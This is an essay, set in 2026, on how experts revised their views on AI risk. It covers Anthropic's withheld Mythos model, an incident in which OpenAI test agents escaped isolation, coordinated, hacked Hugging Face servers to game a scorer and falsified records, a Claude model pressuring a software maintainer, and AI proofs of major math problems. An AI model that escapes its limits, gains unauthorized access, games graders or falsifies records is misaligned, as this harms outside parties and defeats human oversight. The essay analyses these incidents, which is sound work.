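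LeCun also attacked the ban, comparing it to banning the printing press and calling it "mediaeval" in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). This was consistent with his view that the danger was imaginary. Newport's warning of "cyber mayhem" in September was also consistent with his earlier position. In April he had accepted that language models were creating serious security problems and had doubted only that Mythos made them much worse.

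Anthropic has kept some restrictions. In October it began offering its strongest security abilities, including those of Claude Mythos 5.1, to professionals who apply and pass its checks. If the April warning had been purely a stunt, the company would have had less reason to keep vetting customers six months later, although it can also sell a vetted service.

### When distrust stops being useful

An outsider in April had good reason to doubt Anthropic. Companies rarely turn down revenue for ethical reasons, and an AI company benefits when investors and customers believe its product is frighteningly powerful. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement. The company could also have let AISI publish its findings first and organized the repairs quietly, but it launched the project with famous partners and a polished website. If a company would issue the same warning whether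 or not the danger was real, the public can't judge the danger from the warning alone.

That is a reason to look for other evidence, but distrust can also lead to the reasoning Spee described in witch trials. If withholding a model is a publicity stunt and releasing it proves the danger was invented, nothing Anthropic did could count in its favor. People who believed the warning can reason the same way, treating a disaster as proof that they were right and a quiet summer as proof that the repairs worked. Others can take a quiet summer as proof that there was no danger, as many people did when little went wrong in 2000 after programmers had spent years fixing software that could not handle the date.

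Some safety advocates thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the disbelief. They worried that the public would tire of alarming claims about AI that sounded self-serving or poorly supported, and might then ignore a later warning that mattered more. They also thought the argument over security bugs had hidden the larger point that general improvements in AI keep producing dangerous abilities nobody specifically trained for, and that the next one may have nothing to do with hacking.

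They proposed that independent bodies announce such findings, and said Anthropic should have compared Mythos with other companies' models and been franker about its conflict of interest. Schneier and Lie wanted outside audits to serve much the same purpose. The proposal makes sense because an institute with nothing to sell is less likely to report a danger that isn't there. It would not persuade everyone, since some readers already suspect independent testers of colluding with the companies.

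Other advocates replied that the main audience in April was software makers and governments, not the general public. They needed to know quickly and could examine the bugs for themselves. A company that waits until it can convince newspaper readers may warn too late. Both groups of advocates could have had what they wanted if Anthropic had told the software makers at once and left the public announcement to AISI.

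## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

Critics were still arguing over whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which each agent must use a specified flaw to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Between July 8 and July 13, 2026, many of them got around those limits, exchanged notes on an improvised message board and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

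By then, few people doubted that AI models could hack. The break-in was evidence about what agents do without permission, so it is more relevant to how dangerous AI is than to how capable it is.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board when the attack began.

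From the agents' written reasoning, the text a model generates before it acts, the investigators inferred that most had joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. But within hours, agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the whole effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

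The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, and the investigators agreed to answer only seven questions. OpenAI also kept the right to redact non-public information from the report and gave the investigators no access to the main model involved. Because there was so much text, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong thread about the report, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent. The investigators had already stated that the report disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. Their account was also more alarming than OpenAI's, so the company's influence more likely softened the findings than inflated them.

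### Lost control, a bad test, negligence or hype

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the findings confirmed what safety advocates had long feared. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he called the events "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He had worried in August 2025 that GPT-5's poor reception would stop officials from preparing for AGI, so the break-in strengthened an opinion he already held. He complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem* that the company regarded the problem as "mostly prosaic". OpenAI did call the incident a "warning shot", but most of its remedies were practical, such as better isolation and more monitoring.

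Other people saw the incident as a badly run test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, said that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor, thought OpenAI had failed at "101 stuff". The test was certainly part of the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before.

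But impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. A person given an impossible job can say so, and customers will sometimes give agents impossible jobs without realizing it. OpenAI also found that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training in May and June, before this round of tests.

Two OpenAI employees have the best claim to have foreseen the trouble. Months before the break-in, they warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes further warning signs that OpenAI acknowledged missing.

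California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16 based on negligence. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta and Delaware's attorney general had written to OpenAI in September 2025 about whether its chatbot was safe for children, so he was extending an existing concern about carelessness to a new kind of harm. Fifteen states made a similar charge in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

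In their complaint, California's lawyers dismissed science fiction, then a few pages later quoted current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The two passages are compatible, because the danger of losing control of an AI is what makes carelessness with it negligent. Negligence and lost control are rival explanations only if ordinary care would have prevented the attack, which the complaint does not establish.

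Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That is a reasonable objection to the choice of defendant, but it does not excuse OpenAI. By the company's own account, the alarm that led it to discover the break-in went off on July 19, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face.

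In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) blamed the panic on "a willingness to swallow industry-led narratives" about how powerful agents are. He had already reached a similar conclusion in *Owned*, his 2025 book about tech billionaires' influence over journalists. He argued that the agents had not really been "hacking", because OpenAI had not restricted them properly. But access can be unauthorized even when nothing blocks it. The agents ran commands on dozens of another company's servers, and in some of their reasoning they described this as unauthorized. The charge of industry promotion also fits this case less well than it fitted Mythos, since outsiders supplied the most alarming findings and OpenAI ended up in court.

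The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a narrower objection to a popular account by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which described three secret "AI civilizations" at OpenAI whose agents became giddy, desperately wanted things and died. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprinted Seth's reply that agents feel nothing, and that describing them this way distracts from lax testing and encourages calls for AI rights. Seth was applying a view he had already argued in *Being You* (2021), that intelligence and consciousness are separate.

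He was right that the records aren't evidence of feelings. But he also denied that agents want things or figure things out, and wrote that they do what their code tells them. Nobody at OpenAI had written code telling them to attack Hugging Face. Saying that an agent was trying to learn about the scorer helps predict its next action, just as saying that a chess program is trying to trap a queen helps predict its next move. Neither description implies an inner life, and an agent can do damage without one.

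Marcus agreed with Seth but put more of the blame on OpenAI's executives and the government. He said the episode was "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about" for three years. His record partly supports this, because in 2024 he said that unreliable systems were already dangerous and asked for a dedicated regulator. But in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked a working business, he called Anthropic's warning about Mythos overblown.

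Marcus also wrote in September that rogue agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". Eleven days later, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compared them to a car with defective brakes. The two descriptions conflict, since a car with defective brakes does not do what its makers designed it to do. The car comparison better fits both the break-in and his older complaint about unreliability.

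### Had safety advocates predicted it?

Safety researchers had two relevant theories, reward hacking and instrumental convergence. In reward hacking, the milder one, a system trained to get high scores finds ways to score that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an agent kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. Instrumental convergence, the more alarming theory, holds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to seek access, resources and control, and to stop people from interfering.

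METR found that the agents were trying to pass a test, which fits reward hacking very well. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, but the investigators saw only small trials of this technique, and it was aimed at the automatic scorer. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some agents also sacrificed their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a simple view that each machine protects itself.

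Other findings fit instrumental convergence better. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Many continued even though they recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Yudkowsky and Bensinger had made a related argument to Barnett in 2023, that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. The dull goal doesn't count against their view either, since Soares's enchanted broom was only filling a cauldron.

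Suppose someone considers the two theories equally likely, and thinks determined efforts to deceive human overseers are 40% likely if the alarming theory is true and 10% likely if the milder one is. Hardly any such efforts turned up, so that person's confidence in the alarming theory should fall from 50% to 40%. The break-in could still be a reason for more concern under either theory, because reward hacking was enough to cause a real attack on a company.

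Several earlier warnings came close to describing the problem. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the growing "situational awareness" of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool (Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, 2025). Many agents went to Hugging Face because they reasoned about their own position and how they would be graded, but Clark's warning was too general to count as a forecast of the break-in. METR had better evidence, because it had already documented dozens of smaller incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

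The details surprised even people who had expected trouble. A LessWrong moderator wrote that the behavior was predictable "in the macro", but admitted to having had no accurate predictions of how the agents would reason or recruit one another. Cotra, one of the investigators, had argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that ordinary training could teach models to deceive people for the sake of high scores. Yet Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, listed five things she had got wrong at the start of the investigation:

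- She expected a few agents, not 1,200.
- She thought they might occasionally have seen one another's files, not built several message boards.
- She assumed they were stealing answers.
- She did not expect them to take risks with their own tasks to help others.
- She had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to falsify their records before.

This is unusually clear evidence of updating, because she set out what she had believed and how the records contradicted it. Her conclusion is harder to assess. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but no scale exists for checking that percentage. On August 30 she forecast more specifically that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, by the end of February 2027. A successful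 hidden operation would be hard to see, so companies would have to test for the ability deliberately.

### October's disclosures and November's warnings

An expert quoted in Scientific American's early coverage predicted that such "unforeseen" events would become more common. Marcus (2026) noted in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that by late September, Axios was reporting tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The total is hard to interpret because it combines minor and serious incidents and because companies find more incidents when they look harder.

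In October, AISI described a July test in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and said that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which weakens the explanation that it had mistaken the situation for a game. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so their better behavior may not carry over fully to real work.

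Anthropic then also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These disclosures make it harder to attribute the July break-in to one company's mistake or one flawed test. They do not rule out negligence, since more than one company could have been careless.

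At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026) reports his reasoning, which starts from reward hacking. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading. He had raised a version of this concern in *What failure looks like* (2019), and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The three-year period is new. Because he said "high" instead of giving a number, it is impossible to say how much his estimate rose, or how much it should fall if 2029 passes without a takeover.

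Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. The remark suggests a shorter timeline than the 5 to 20 years he predicted in 2023, but it is too vague to score as a prediction.

### One optimist's explanation

Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, used to be excited about AI and is now extremely worried. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) explains the change one subject at a time, stating what he used to believe and why, then what changed.

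| Subject | Earlier belief | Belief in September 2026 | What he credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | People would still find work after AGI, as they did after earlier automation | AI might leave people without work, and therefore without political power | Arguments he worked out in his own essays |
| Alignment | A normal engineering problem, since early chatbots understood morality and could do little harm | Abilities are growing far faster than control | Reinforcement learning since about 2024, and more serious incidents |
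| Control | People would want to stay in charge | People will probably hand power to AI | AI-written articles and books, coding agents, and people who treat chatbots as oracles |

Borretti published the essay thirteen days after METR's report, but its only reference to the break-in is a link on the word "Incidents". He says he changed his mind about control through a gradual accumulation of "tiny little grains of evidence", and most of the evidence he lists is from ordinary life online.

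His account of alignment is the most convincing. He had given reasons for his optimism, and newer training methods and more capable agents weakened them. But he overstates the case when he says that reinforcement learning agents work "exactly like Yudkowsky says", since the agents in July rarely tried to deceive humans and some gave up their own chances of success for the group. He doesn't attribute his change of mind on economics to any event. Finding a flaw in an old argument is a good reason to change one's mind, but it is different from responding to new evidence.

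The case about control depends on how independent his pieces of evidence are. Suppose he began undecided and collected ten observations, each 1.3 times as likely if people will hand over power as if they won't. If the observations were independent, together they would raise his confidence from 50% to about 93%. But many of his examples are of people using AI to write blog posts, code, papers and books, and these may all happen because AI makes writing easy. If the ten observations amounted to only one, his confidence should rise to about 57%.

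## AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

The July break-in gave people reason to doubt that AI companies could control their agents. In the months around it, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades. This made the systems' ability much harder to doubt, and critics increasingly turned to other objections.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Critics usually replied that solving contest problems is not research. A contestant has four and a half hours for three problems and knows that each has a fairly short solution, while a researcher may spend years on a question that has no short solution.

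Eleven mathematicians tested AI systems in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished work. They had already solved the questions but kept the answers encrypted, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. OpenAI's and Google's systems each got about half right. This test was closer to research, but the mathematicians had picked the questions and knew that each had a short proof. Before a second round in June, a model settled a question that no mathematician had been able to answer.

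| Date | What AI systems did | Leading objection | Had critics said it before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad | Contest problems are not research | Yes, about human contestants too |
| February 2026 | Answered about half of the First Proof questions | People already knew the answers | It followed from the design of the test |
| May 2026 | Disproved a conjecture about distances between points | Patient search for a counterexample is not new theory | Mostly new |
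| September 2026 | Showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down | Rivals and earlier mathematicians deserved more credit | New in mathematics, but ethics critics had long complained about uncredited work |
| October 2026 | Solved or advanced 372 problems at once | OpenAI hid its methods and harmed the field | The first part, yes; the second was largely new |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis | Nobody understands the proof, and a gifted mathematician guided it | The first part dates from the 1970s |

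### Marcus's questions in May and October

The May result concerned a question Paul Erdős asked 80 years ago. Among *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős believed the maximum grows hardly faster than *n*. More precisely, for any ε above zero, it should stay below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit for arbitrarily large *n*.

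The next day Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive" and printed an email from Newport explaining how the model had succeeded. Drawing on Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who had reviewed the model's full output, Newport wrote that most people who worked on the conjecture had tried to prove it because they shared Erdős's belief that it was true, whereas the model persistently extended existing techniques to disprove it. He compared the model to software that helps architects design more daring buildings but is not a better architect than they are. He suspected that the experiment had more to do with marketing than with mathematics, and expected the field to turn to smaller, cheaper models with more elaborate software around them.

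Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the model worked, whether it was good at other things, or how many problems it had failed to solve. "We have a numerator but not a denominator," he said.

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered 63% of the problems fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most were general proofs, which Newport's account of the May result could not explain. Each result took about three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Newport was right that the cost would fall, but the results came from another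 of OpenAI's most advanced models, not a small one built for mathematics.

Marcus (2026) responded the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, a short post he wrote in haste before a long flight. He left out the argument about counterexamples and complained that OpenAI had described its method only as the "same procedure" with an unreleased model, a description that "would never pass peer review". He wanted to know how OpenAI had trained the model, how often it failed, and whether it wrote each proof in one attempt or went back and forth with Lean, the program that checks proofs. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever".

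Marcus had asked how many problems OpenAI's model attempted. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had reported that OpenAI gave it about 4,000, so it had succeeded on about 9%. OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. The difference shows why Marcus was right to ask, since the rate depends heavily on which problems a company chooses.

A low success rate mainly raises the cost of each solved problem. It does not make any of the 372 results less true. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each solved problem cost OpenAI nearly eleven times as much as the successful attempt alone, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. That is still far less than a university pays a mathematician for a year.

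The complaint about disclosure has held up better. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. Marcus had objected to the same secrecy when GPT-4 came out in 2023, so he did not invent this argument to replace one that had failed. The secrecy is a good reason to doubt claims about how the model works, but not the proofs, since anyone can check a proof without knowing how it was found. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the problems.

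Marcus stressed the role of Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, and doubted that current AI could have found it alone. He may be right about that proof, but human guidance can hardly explain most of the October results. Nobody can have closely guided a model through 4,000 problems at about three hours each, although so few prompts have been published that outsiders can't rule out that some contained useful hints.

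### Credit and the harm to mathematicians

After ten further results in August, OpenAI announced on September 8 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model showed that a smooth flow pushed by a smooth outside force can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) estimated that the computing cost $15 million or more. The case with no outside force remained open.

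The argument that followed was about who deserved credit. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster's account of how the Navier–Stokes solution came about differed substantially from OpenAI's. Aaronson did not try to settle the dispute, but wrote that some might call it "unsportsmanlike" of OpenAI to step in with far greater resources once it heard of the pair's progress. Both sides agreed that all of the work relied on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

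Buckmaster does not deserve the suspicion due to a critic who had said that AI could never solve such a problem and then complained about the credit. His own collaborator worked for an AI company, and in the statement he released that night, he called the situation a "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) took his comparison seriously enough to ask whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess. Six weeks later, in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) urged his colleagues to protect the ideas of graduate students and recent PhDs and to recognize their contributions.

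The October release widened a dispute between two teams into one about the whole profession. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the highest award for mathematicians under 40. Many were also alarmed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. He said the problems give researchers long-term goals and a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used up hundreds of them overnight. He also objected that OpenAI named no authors, submitted nothing to journals and had trained its models on reasoning that mathematicians had published for free. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning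 the craft.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the most respected living mathematician, shared some of these worries. In 2024 he was unimpressed by OpenAI's o1 model but hopeful about people and machines working together. By July 2026 he was raising questions about AI in a public lecture (Marcus, *Two dire warnings*, 2026). After the October release, he said that it had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and might discourage mathematicians from sharing problems they hoped to work on (EconoTimes, *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work*, 2026). He did not dispute the mathematics, and within two weeks of the release he had posted his own sketch of one of its main proofs.

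Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but that turned out to be too late. His worries about junior researchers do not depend on that guess, and the faster progress made them more pressing.

The harshest response came from the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians whose statement Tao reposted on his blog as a guest contribution. *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," calls the release "a demonstration of power," and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accuses the company of ignoring its own advisers. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), whose members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had announced its formation in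 September. According to the association, the group's first advice was that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all.

Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had released the results on the same group's recommendation. Both accounts could be accurate if the advisers opposed such tests but preferred publication to secrecy once the results existed. Aaronson had little patience with the association, and imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught genius Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all these bizarre identities. He argued that anyone may work on an open problem, including a hated corporation. He also wrote that nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers had models this good, and that mathematicians had not explained why the public would benefit from one.

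This is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep the problems for people, but it does not answer Wilton. OpenAI could have solved just as many problems and still met most of Wilton's complaints by naming the people responsible, disclosing how it chose the problems and releasing the papers at a pace that readers could manage. Aaronson himself wanted mathematicians to hold the companies' "feet to the fire".

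### Proofs that nobody could read

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln(*x*) is prime. If each number were prime at random with that probability, the count of primes up to *n* would usually differ from its expected value by roughly √*n*. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the actual count differs from that expected value by little more than √*n*.

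In October OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the error in predicting the number of primes below *n* can be as large as about *n*^(7/8). There are about 18 sextillion primes below 10²⁴. Leaving out smaller factors, the October result limits the error for that number to about one sextillion (10²¹), while the full hypothesis limits it to about one trillion (10¹²).

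Alpöge published the full proof on November 20 as 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had made similar complaints about OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes solution, which Landymore (2026) described as borderline incomprehensible in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense*.

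The objection is much older than language models. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by using a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and critics complained that no person could review the whole proof. Many mathematicians sincerely believe that the purpose of a proof is to help people understand why something is true. Nicholas Williams restated this view two days after the October release, while admitting that the ability to solve problems no longer set mathematicians apart.

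*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the day after Alpöge's announcement, several checking programs had confirmed that his code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly and proves it. A correct proof is useful even if nobody understands any of the code, because mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption.

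Some of the October proofs also became readable surprisingly fast. One rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would badly disturb the pattern of the primes. Within a month, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described a competition to find the shortest version of that proof. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant version in conversation with GPT-6 Astra, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, produced a three-page version.

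The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. On the night OpenAI released its proof, she told him that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that its citations were often irrelevant. Four weeks later she gave a three-hour public lecture on it. According to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she explained where earlier attempts had failed and how a code the model had invented got around the obstacle. She did not reach the last part of the argument.

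In October, it was therefore too early to say that such proofs teach people nothing. But experts had chosen these two proofs because they cared about them, and they relied on AI to explain what AI had written. Experts may never put as much effort into the hundreds of other papers in the release.

The Riemann proof is much longer and may take years to understand. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they were fairly sure that solving it would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If he was right, the proof's 17.4 million lines contain something important. The proof was two days old when Marcus observed that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it. Readers may also get help from Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready.

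### Does the ability extend beyond mathematics?

Marcus and Newport questioned the results' generality in May, and Marcus has kept doing so. Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He argued that mathematics and programming suit language models, and that OpenAI would have shown the May model doing work that companies would pay a lot for if it were brilliant in a more general way. This is a reasonable inference about one announcement, but it is weak evidence about what the model could do, because a famous open problem makes a good advertisement when everyone can agree on whether the model solved it.

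Yudkowsky drew a much more alarming conclusion from the same feature of mathematics. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) wrote that the proof might be a sign of approaching superintelligence, or that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

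Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less about the mathematics than it seems. Both think progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. They mainly disagree about how much of AI research is like that. A program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but none can reliably tell whether a proposed experiment is worth running. The evidence is split in the same way. METR estimated in November that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, but METR's staff found none of the new tests that models designed for them useful. An AI without general ability could still speed up the checkable part of AI research, so Marcus's doubts about generality are less reassuring than they seem.

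### Aaronson's message to 2006

Aaronson described his change of mind a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and many of his colleagues had dismissed the idea that AI might take over the world in their lifetimes. They used to say there would be plenty of warning, because people would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and see AI solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even a Clay problem. They would say, "*That* will be the time to panic!" Both had now happened. He called his current view the skeptical position of 2006, updated for late 2026, and wrote it as a long scream in capital letters.

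He accused others of playing a "neverending shell game", in which they respond to each dramatic AI advance by saying that nobody ever doubted it was possible, then name another feat that would really change their minds. To avoid this, he proposed imagining the latest news sent back twenty years. If his younger self would have called it the beginning of the Singularity, he was not allowed to take that back. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been "*right*" about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong*".

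This is a real concession, since Aaronson published an essay titled *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* as recently as 2023. His account is weakened by his reconstructing the warning signs of 2006 from memory, without quoting anything from the time, because people tend to remember old predictions as better than they were.

He named no one who played the shell game, but there is some evidence that people did. The day after the October release, Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, noticed that some mathematicians were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields were not very important. He thought he had already passed that stage himself. The charge is less fair as a description of the whole debate. Buckmaster, Wilton and Tao objected to OpenAI's conduct or its effects on young researchers, and none of their objections depended on the model being weak. The charge fits Marcus better, since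 he has answered each new result with reasons not to make too much of it, but he had named his tests beforehand. Most of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Brundage lie outside mathematics, and his questions about disclosure and generality were the same in October as in May.

Aaronson's test makes it harder to forget what once seemed impossible. But it works only if people in the past knew which achievements would matter, and sometimes they did not. News of Deep Blue's victory would have wrongly convinced Hofstadter in 1979 that a generally intelligent program existed. A skeptic can therefore fail the test honestly, by explaining what people have since learned about how a machine did the task. That argument is harder to make in 2026, because the same kind of model now proves theorems, writes software and breaks into servers.

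The test works better for ability than for danger. Suppose someone in 2006 saw a 10% chance of superhuman AI by 2040, and a 20% chance that people would lose control of it if it came. Their estimate of the chance of losing control by 2040 was then 2%. After the Riemann proof, they might reasonably raise the first number to 70%, which would make the overall risk 14%. But the proof gives them almost no reason to change the second number, because an obedient AI and a treacherous one could both have found it. The break-in is the news that bears on control, though it was on Aaronson's list for a different reason.

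Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and said that people had named it in advance. It does appear in older writing about AI risk, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Williams cites. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing equipment. This shows how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, but not that any AI able to find the proof must be dangerous. Claude helped to find it without trying to seize resources, though that is only slightly comforting because Bostrom was imagining a far more powerful machine. If the proof is a warning, each year that AI failed to find a proof should have made Yudkowsky a little less worried.

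He also compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. The comparison implies that the danger lies in what the same methods might produce next, not in the proof itself. Aaronson wrote that people no longer had to believe in "arguments and extrapolations", only in the front page. He was right about what AI can do, but predicting a catastrophe still requires an argument about whether people will be able to control AI. Aaronson acknowledged "enormous uncertainty" about how the rest of people's lives would look.

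## What surveys, forecasts and forum data show about who changed their minds

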